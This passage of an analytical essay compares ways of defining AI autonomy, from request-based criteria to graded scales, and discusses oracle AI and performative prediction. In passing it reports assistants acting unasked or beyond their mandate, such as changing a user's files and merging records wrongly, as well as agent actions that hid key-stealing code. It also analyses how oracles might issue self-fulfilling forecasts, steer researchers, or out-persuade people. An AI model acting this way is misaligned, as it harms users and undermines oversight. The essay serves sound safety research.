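Some inputs are hard to classify even with this test. If somebody says "It's cold in here" near a home assistant that controls the heating, the sentence may be a hint to the assistant or a remark to a guest, and the microphone picks up the same words either way. A system can also treat silence as an observation. The prompt for Miru, one of the companions that Feng and colleagues examined, describes a user's silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. It treats a long silence as a reason to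 send a light greeting, which is unasked because the silence is not a request.

When it is unclear whether an input is a request or an observation, it seems safer to treat it as an observation. If it was actually a request, the system will look more autonomous than it is, and people may supervise it more than they need to. Mistaking an observation for a request would hide the fact that nobody asked for the output. This rule makes Harth's criterion somewhat less simple, because somebody has to interpret the inputs.

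### Work done between questions

A system can also be busy between queries without producing any output. A language model often receives some background material c, such as a document, together with a question q, and does all its reasoning at that point. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had the model start earlier. While it would otherwise be idle, it rewrites the background as c′, adding inferences that might be useful later. They write the two stages as

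S(c) → c′, followed by T_b(q, c′) → a,

where a is the answer and b is the amount of computation available for answering, which can be much smaller than usual. If c is a table of a shop's monthly sales, for example, the model might work out the yearly total and the best month in advance.

To test this, Lin and colleagues split existing mathematics problems into background and question. The models needed about a fifth as much computation at answering time to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computation at answering time costs ten times as much as computation in advance. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. However, when models had plenty of computation for answering, the ordinary method did slightly better on one of the two main problem sets.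 Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra inferences may distract the model. The experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

Such a system is non-autonomous by Harth's criterion, because rewriting the background is an internal action. Floridi and Sanders would presumably disagree, since the system changes its state without a stimulus. Harth's classification seems right, because if nobody ever asks about the sales table, the model's work on it has no effect outside the system except for the electricity it uses.

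But the unrequested work can affect later answers. In Wang's terms, an oracle whose hidden state changes is generally no longer stationary, so the distribution of answers to the same question may change from one day to the next. Feng and colleagues describe an assistant named Sentient that uses idle periods to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user. Its replies may then change without explanation. Suppose that one night, without being asked, it wrongly merges two contacts named Anna. A week later, the user asks it to email Anna, and it writes to the wrong person.

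Where the system keeps its results also matters. A file that only the system reads is part of its internal state, but a change to a document that colleagues use is an output. Looking something up online in preparation is also an output, because the request reaches another computer. dylan-heartbeat, for instance, can save diary entries about the times it sent no message. Feng and colleagues found no code that passes these entries back to the model, so the entries affect nothing unless a person or another program opens the file.

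The definition can therefore stay the same, but the list of outputs has to include any storage that other people or programs can read. Keeping a log of what the system changed between queries would also help. The log wouldn't change how the system is classified, but the user could use it to find out why the email went to the wrong Anna.

### A model in a loop with no task

In the cases so far, someone had given the system a purpose. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried to remove that too. He ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop, three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became part of its input in the next. The model could store and retrieve notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly but didn't start conversations. It had no tools for acting on anything else. Szeider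 told each model in the prompt that it had no external task and "can do what you want".

He sorted the runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the model set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 produced a new version of an algorithm that imitates ant colonies, followed by a program to test it. The model couldn't run the program, but it found four errors by going through the code.
- In four runs, the model designed experiments on its own behaviour. A run of Gemini 2.5 Pro included a prediction that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator. The cycle began with a look at its stored notes instead.
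- In the remaining seven runs, the model wrote mostly philosophical text about its own nature. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 went this way.

All six runs of the two OpenAI models fell into the project pattern. Szeider kept the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, close to zero for every model, and this may explain some of the consistency. But it can't explain all of it, since Grok 4 ran at a temperature of exactly zero and was the only model to show all three patterns.

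No model asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is weak evidence about what such systems would do with more freedom, since the runs were short and the models could affect the outside world only by sending messages. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and doesn't take them as signs of self-awareness.

Szeider's description of the behaviour as unprompted is only partly true. His prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so the models roughly followed their instructions. The study shows what a model produces when people let it choose the subject, but it can't show whether a model would start by itself, because the loop started every cycle.

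Under Harth's criterion, the classification depends on whether "do what you want" is a query. If it isn't, the loop and the model together are autonomous, because they send the operator messages that nobody requested. The average number of messages per run ranged from 0.7 for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. If it is a query, no result could ever complete it, so it stays pending and every later output counts as requested. The system is then non-autonomous whatever it does.

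That can't be right, which suggests that a request should keep a query pending only if it describes a result that would complete the request. "Tidy up my customer records" more or less meets this condition. When a request doesn't meet it, as with "do what you want", the query should end with the first reply. The same condition deals with a start button that merely boots an agent, and with Bostrom's genie when somebody has told it to run a company well.

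Some requests are borderline under this condition, such as "keep my inbox tidy", which describes a state to maintain. Adding a date, like "until Friday", would give the request an end, and the limit on outputs would still apply until then.

### Who can stop it

A user who finds 60 unwanted emails in her outbox will first want to prevent the next one. The criterion doesn't help her, because how a system started doesn't determine who can stop it. A request to stop is an input, and a system that has to accept every input may still not act on it.

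Feng and colleagues found that limits were only as reliable as whatever enforced them. The code in Sentient holds back notifications during the user's quiet hours, whatever the model has written. The developers of GAIA, another assistant, only ask the model in its prompt not to repeat offers that the user has declined. In Leon, a third assistant, a model judges whether the user's reply was a refusal, and if so, the code makes suggestions of that kind less frequent. The model might or might not count a reply such as "maybe later" as a refusal.

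Users can't tell from the conversation alone which arrangement they have, and some find out when something goes wrong. One interviewee's companion changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She then restricted it to reading files, which worked better than another instruction would have because it didn't depend on the model following instructions.

The table below shows the answers to three questions about one example of each hard case. The entries for the shop owner's system and the car assume that their makers provided a way to interrupt them.

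| Case | Who starts it? | How many outputs follow? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying customer records | The shop owner, with one request | 3,460 in the example, with no fixed limit | The owner, if she notices in time |
| OpenClaw's heartbeat | A timer, which is on by default | Any number during each of 48 wake-ups a day | The user, by changing the settings |
| Car on a requested trip | The passenger, by entering an address | 108,000 steering commands an hour | The passenger, with a stop button |
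| Rewriting background material between questions | The software, while the model is idle | None until the next question | Whoever runs the software |
| Szeider's loop with no task | The researcher | On average 0.7 to 8.3 messages per run, depending on the model | The researcher, and the loop itself after ten cycles |

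## Degrees of autonomy in place of a yes-or-no test

Harth's criterion puts a calculator and the shop owner's record-tidying system in the same class, because both wait for a request. Most people who write about AI agents avoid this result by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and official definitions tend to do the same. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", and its preamble explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The Act doesn't number the levels or specify whether typing a request counts as involvement, so a chatbot and an assistant that starts itself on a timer can both meet the definition.

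The best-known numbered scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with one or several functions while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a Level 5 car never needs one.

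These levels measure how much of the driving is left to a person, which has little to do with who initiates it. A Level 5 car may stay in the garage until somebody books a trip. Automatic emergency braking acts without being asked, but it counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment.

### What the user still has to do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, applied a similar idea to software. (The study of AI companions was by a different Feng.) They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. In their running example, a user asks for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT. The model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level:

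- Level 1, operator. She plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her code as she types.
- Level 2, collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. It reads the reports while she analyses the data, and she can take over its share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks her which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, though she may have no way to take over.
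- Level 4, approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs permission, for example to use a password. It chooses a format for the report and asks her to confirm, whereas at Level 3 it would ask what she wanted from the report.
- Level 5, observer. The agent delivers a finished report. She can read its activity log and switch it off, but she has no other influence on it.

Since only the user's role changes, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

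Their definition of a user matters for Harth's criterion. A user is whoever "issues an initial request for the agent's services", whether a person or another AI system. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent doesn't become a user by asking the chatbot to clarify something, because it didn't issue the initial request.

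The five levels therefore describe what happens after a request. A system that starts itself has no user in this sense, unless one counts the person who set it up. A system's level also doesn't show whether it acts unasked. The Level 5 agent in the example is non-autonomous by Harth's criterion, because the user's request is pending until the report is finished. A Level 1 assistant may offer suggestions to someone who hasn't asked for any, as long as it doesn't act on them without approval. Since a suggestion on a screen is an output, an assistant that does this is autonomous by the same criterion.

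Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. A tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a threshold T, the tester repeats the tasks and offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches T. The help it needed determines its level. This procedure fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. If developers gave the agent a better model without changing any controls, it might reach T with less help and move up a level.

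### How far the model controls the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looks at the program instead of the user. It grades a system by how much of the program's flow the model determines, using a scale adapted from earlier work at the AI company Hugging Face. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an online shop's customer service.

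| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The program displays the model's reply |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | The model sends a complaint to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model looks up order 4417 |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with which step | The model checks the order, issues a refund and decides whether to do more |
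| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | The model writes and runs its own program to change customer accounts |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should stop before the last level because risks to people grow as people cede control. Up to the fourth level, developers still decide which code a system can use and could, for instance, block all communication with third parties. A system that writes and runs its own code could get around such limits in ways nobody foresaw. The researchers found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, while systems that leave people some control offered a better balance of benefits and risks. As a warning, they cite an incident in 1980, when computers wrongly reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

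The argument about code is stronger than the historical example. Those warning computers didn't write their own programs, so the incident supports human checks on any system with serious consequences, rather than a line between the fourth and fifth levels. That line is also unclear. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table requires only that the model creates and executes new code. A coding assistant that runs its programs inside a sealed test environment fits the description in the table but arguably not the one in the text.

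Even a system at the top of this scale may act only on request. Mitchell and colleagues' sample code for that level takes a user's request as its input. They treat initiative separately, as "proactivity", meaning goal-directed behaviour that a user hasn't directly specified. Their example is a system that monitors a refrigerator and, without the owner's knowledge, buys whatever is running out. The model in such a system might only choose between "order milk" and "do nothing", which would make it a router, one step above the bottom of the scale.

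Proactivity is close to Harth's criterion but not identical. If the owner had told the system always to keep milk in the house, buying milk would no longer be very proactive, because she would have specified the goal, but she still wouldn't have asked for Tuesday's order.

### Autonomy as one dimension of four

A single scale also can't distinguish between a system that controls little and one that controls a power station. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore grade agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5:

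- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted its levels from the ones for cars. At A.2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over. At A.3, the system does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people.
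- Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly to breaking a goal into many subgoals and, at the top, generating new goals.
- Generality is the range of tasks a system can do.

If only people read an oracle's answers, it works in a mediated environment. A system with intermediate impact there gets E.3, the same grade as a system with limited impact in a physical environment. A test based on whether a system has a body would therefore miss that an influential adviser can match a robot on this dimension.

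Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving car:

| Grade from 0 to 5 | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a higher autonomy grade than ChatGPT-3.5, although people have to start AlphaGo's games and ChatGPT-3.5 needs human input to begin a task. They count this need for a human to start the system as one form of dependence among others, such as ChatGPT's need for somebody to check its facts. A reader can't tell from the grade which form of dependence produced it.

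### How long agents run before a person steps in

These scales classify designs, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used one product, the coding assistant Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Its main measure is the length of a turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

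Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back to work after the holidays.

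Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a new model did the same work twice as fast, its turns would be half as long, and it would seem less autonomous even though nobody was supervising it more closely.

The study also measured how people supervise the assistant. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the assistant work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more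 correction.

The assistant also often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). A model classified the reasons, and the data don't show whether the assistant stopped at the right moments.

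Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. If every action counts as an output, then k, the largest number of outputs per query, is above 100 for Claude Code, but some actions only read files, so the count of outputs is lower. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

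Turn length and actions per prompt can't measure initiative, because both are measured only after somebody has sent a prompt. The second study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which presumably includes scheduled runs.

The February study comes a little closer with a separate sample of nearly a million actions by software that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude rated each action's autonomy from 1 to 10. Automated health checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0, but so did a group of actions that hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, and somebody running a test has usually asked for the result. The score measures how independently the system seems to be operating, so an action can score highly whether or not anybody requested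 it.

### Why METR's time horizon measures something else

People often cite another number as evidence of how autonomous models have become. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and one can write it as

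p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half. With h = 5 hours and, for illustration, β = 1, the model would succeed on about 91% of half-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly 5 hours, whereas only one Claude Code turn in a thousand in Anthropic's data lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two figures don't conflict. Anthropic points out that METR's figure describes how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. A model could take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. Anthropic also notes that METR tests models without anyone interrupting them.

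A time horizon is easy to confuse with a running time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes METR as having found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for" at least 16 hours. Neither quantity measures initiative. In METR's tests, somebody gives the model each task, so a model that never did anything unasked could have a time horizon of a month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite METR's work as a way to measure goal complexity, which seems to fit it better than autonomy does.

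### One coding assistant on every scale

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5 to fix a failing test. The assistant reads the files, writes a fix and runs the test, repeating this until the test passes, and it contacts her only if it gets stuck. In a second version, she plans the fix and approves every command. A third version works like the first, except that a timer starts it each night to look for failing tests.

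| Scale | Works alone after a prompt | She plans and approves each command | Timer starts it each night |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role | Level 4 | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Control of program flow | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Autonomy, A.0 to A.5 | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 |
| METR's time horizon | Nearly 5 hours | Nearly 5 hours | Nearly 5 hours |
| Harth's criterion | Non-autonomous | Non-autonomous | Autonomous |

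Some of these grades are debatable. Feng and colleagues put Devin, a similar coding agent, at Level 4, but the third version gets that level only if the programmer who set the timer counts as its user. The "fully autonomous" grades follow the description in Mitchell and colleagues' table, which doesn't mention approvals. Calling the second version fully autonomous is strange when the programmer can reject every command, and the definition in the text of their paper might avoid this.

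Still, the scales disagree because one measures the user's role and the other measures what the model does. The user's role changes when the programmer starts approving commands, but the model writes and runs code in all three versions. Someone deciding how much of her day the assistant will take up needs the first scale, though she may care more about the second when deciding whether to give it access to a customer database.

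The graded scales handle long tasks much better than Harth's criterion does. They distinguish a calculator from a system that works all day on one instruction, and they show what changes when a user switches off approvals. But the nightly timer, which makes the assistant act when nobody has asked, changes only the last row of the table.

A scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, comes closest to including initiative. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses it to measure how much of its own AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026. It found no work at AL5, where the AI would identify the problem itself, work out what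 to do, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement.

However, AL5 requires a system both to start the work itself and to finish it alone. A system that searched for problems every night, wrote solutions unasked and then waited for permission to deploy them would fall short of AL5. So although no work at Anthropic reaches AL5, many of its systems could still be starting tasks by themselves. Finding out would require recording what started each run, separately from how much help the system needed afterwards.

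## What a system that only answers can still cause

A record of what started each run would show whether a system acts unasked, but not how much effect it has. Harth's criterion has the same limitation, because it restricts when a system affects the world but not how much. A timer that sends its user a fixed "good morning" is autonomous and changes almost nothing. A system that answers a finance minister's question is non-autonomous, even if she devalues the currency because of the answer.

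Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. The simplest way is that people, or machines like the cart in the corridor, do what the answer says. If ten million people a day each ask a medical question, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, the oracle gives 100 dangerous answers a day, even though it answers only when asked.

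An answer can also persuade people, changing what they believe or want, and they may then do things they never asked about. A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, even if it is honest and contains no advice.

### An accurate forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month, and prints the answer p. If p is below 0.5, the depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.05. If p is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

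A common way to score forecasts is the Brier loss. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If q is the true probability of failure once the forecast is in print, the expected loss is

L = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

For an accurate forecast, (p − q)² is zero, leaving only q(1 − q). This term reflects how unpredictable the outcome is and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1.

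| Printed forecast p | True probability q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1100 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.1620 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Either forecast, 0.05 or 0.99, would be accurate if the newspaper printed it. The expected loss for 0.99 is about a fifth of that for 0.05, because the outcome is less uncertain. An oracle that chooses its answer to minimise expected loss therefore answers 0.99, and the bank almost certainly fails.

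This oracle is non-autonomous, since the newspaper asked it, but it is goal-directed, with accuracy as its only goal. Its record would also look excellent. If it did the same to 100 banks, about 99 would fail, as it had forecast, and nobody could tell from the record alone that most would otherwise have survived.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions of this kind performative. In their example, a lender estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts and stock-price predictions can also influence what they predict. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* contrasts unemployment risk scores, which can be self-fulfilling, with pneumonia scores, which can be self-defeating because a prediction of low risk can mislead the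 people who decide on treatment.

To describe this mathematically, Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results when people use the model with those parameters. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the outcomes it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

They call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. They call it performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes it produces, so that retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

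A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose that when the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although the true probability is then only about 0.77. Overstating the probability makes the coin a little more predictable, which more than offsets the error.

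Retraining leads to the stable forecast. If the model first forecasts 0.5, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the next version forecasts 0.7. The versions after that forecast 0.74 and 0.748, and the sequence approaches 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the loss has a suitable shape and the outcomes aren't too sensitive to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a result that doesn't need the limit on sensitivity. If part of the target doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product, suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence is. The size of the predictions may still be off, because the result concerns only direction.

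In the bank example, retraining can settle on either of two forecasts. If the oracle's first forecast is 0.3, banks fail 5% of the time, and retraining moves the forecast to 0.05, where it stays. If the oracle starts at 0.6, the forecast ends at 0.99. The higher starting forecast causes the run, even though the oracle never compares the two outcomes. So removing the oracle's goal doesn't guarantee that its predictions are harmless.

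Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't help much either. A predictor is calibrated when events it forecasts at 30%, for example, happen 30% of the time. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can satisfy a demanding version of calibration on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

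The Brier loss may just be a bad way to reward an oracle. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the theory of such rules mostly assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

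Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without it. They also use a newspaper and a bank, but their depositors react gradually. The true probability of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once printed. The Brier loss for both 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.09. But if the oracle forecasts a run with certainty, the true probability is 0.946 and the loss is 0.054, the lowest available. The oracle therefore gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain when it believes the probability is 94.6%. In the simpler bank example, exaggerating could not lower its loss because the depositors reacted in the same way to every forecast above 0.5.

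Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier loss, has cases where only one forecast is accurate and some inaccurate forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations used simple linear reactions, so this figure is only a rough guide.

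For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the oracle's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. Such a rule penalizes errors extremely unevenly, with errors near 2/3, for instance, penalized vastly more than errors near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, is more optimistic about yes-or-no questions and describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

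Requiring the oracle to be accurate wouldn't save the bank, because a prediction of 0.99 is accurate. A designer could choose a rule that gives 0.05 the better score, but would first have to decide that survival is the better outcome. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that this brings back the problem of giving an AI the right values, which people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

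### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is an attempt to remove the reward for self-fulfilling answers. Each time somebody asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure". If one happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure happens, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

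R = I · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes: the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

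Assume that without a forecast, the depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. After an erasure, an answer of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.0475, as before. An answer of 0.99 can no longer cause a run, so its expected loss is 0.94² + 0.0475, or about 0.93. The counterfactual oracle therefore answers 0.05. When the newspaper prints this answer, the depositors stay and the forecast is accurate.

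The answer usually won't be accurate once people have read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company made 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read.

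Such errors can be useful. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of collapsing if nobody intervenes, and engineers will repair it, lowering the chance to 1%, if the forecast is 0.5 or more. No forecast is accurate here, and an oracle that minimised its Brier loss would answer about 0.5. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.9, which is wrong because the engineers act on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

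### Limits of the counterfactual oracle

The design works only for questions that an automatic system can later check. To learn whether a new medical treatment works, for example, people would have to run the trial after the answer was erased, without having seen it. Training is also slow, because if 1% of answers are erased, 1,000 questions provide only about ten training examples.

After an erasure, people will also want to know the answer they missed, but they must not ask again. If they ask another oracle and read its answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think that in practice people would ask again, perhaps in different words.

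The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle and both ask about the bank. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer but people still read the other's. If the other oracle will answer 0.99, there will be a run anyway, so 0.99 is the right answer for both. By the same reasoning, 0.05 is right for both if the other will answer 0.05, so both of the original self-fulfilling forecasts are possible again. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar case in which two companies' oracles both predict semiconductor prices.

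Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the more basic objection that the counterfactual oracle describes a world where nobody reads its answer, which is not the world its readers are in. This matters for a second bank, whose depositors are more nervous. They react to forecasts as before, but if no forecast appears, the bank fails with probability 0.6. The oracle answers 0.6, the newspaper prints it, and the depositors run. An announcement of 0.05 would have calmed them and been accurate.

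Heitzig worries that an oracle has to choose between several accurate answers, and that a hidden goal could guide the choice. He accepts that answers influence events, since people consult oracles in order to act on what they learn. He proposes that the oracle answer with a set of probabilities fixed by a rule. In simple cases, the set starts with the probability of the event if the oracle gave no answer. One then adds the probabilities that would result if people adopted any part of the set so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For the calm depositors, the set starts with 0.05 and gains nothing more. For the nervous ones, it starts with 0.6 and gains 0.99, assuming that they also run when they see both numbers.

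So Heitzig's rule, too, would cause a run on the second bank. It prevents the oracle from choosing the harmful answer for reasons of its own, but it also prevents the oracle from choosing the harmless one. The rule also requires the oracle to estimate how people would react to every possible answer, which is the knowledge Byrnes wanted to keep out of an oracle.

The filter that Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI might do better here. Publishing the forecast of 0.6 would raise the odds of failure from 1.5:1 to 99:1, a factor of 66, so the filter would withhold it if someone had listed bank failures among the harms to avoid. Even without the forecast, the bank would have a 60% chance of failing.

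### Could a model work out the effect by itself?

The counterfactual design also depends on the oracle learning what its designers intended. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical data, in which none of its own answers ever affected anything. The rules "predict what will happen if nobody reads this" and "predict what will happen once people read this" fit such data equally well, so nobody can tell from the oracle's performance on the data which one it has learned. Even if the training data contained no self-fulfilling forecasts, a capable model could infer from general knowledge about people and banks that a forecast of 0.99 would cause a run.

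This is a serious objection to relying on historical data. It is weaker against training with real erasures, because an oracle that answered 0.99 because it expected people to read the answer would score very badly whenever the answer was erased. Knowing that a forecast would cause a run also isn't a reason to make it. However, if the oracle had acquired another goal that a run would serve, an occasional bad score might not deter it, since with 1% erasures, 99 answers in 100 still reach their readers. The design removes one incentive to manipulate people but can't guarantee that there are no others.

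*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether a model is steering people towards outcomes that are easy to forecast. Researchers would tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, and then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then ask again, but say that they will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when it is told that the researchers will follow its prediction, it may be steering them.

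### How well AI systems persuade people

The bank's depositors reacted to a single number. Most answers are longer, and their wording can also change people's minds. The best current evidence on how strong this effect can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

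In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Software randomly assigned them to a human or an AI persuader, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings compared with the control group.

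| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

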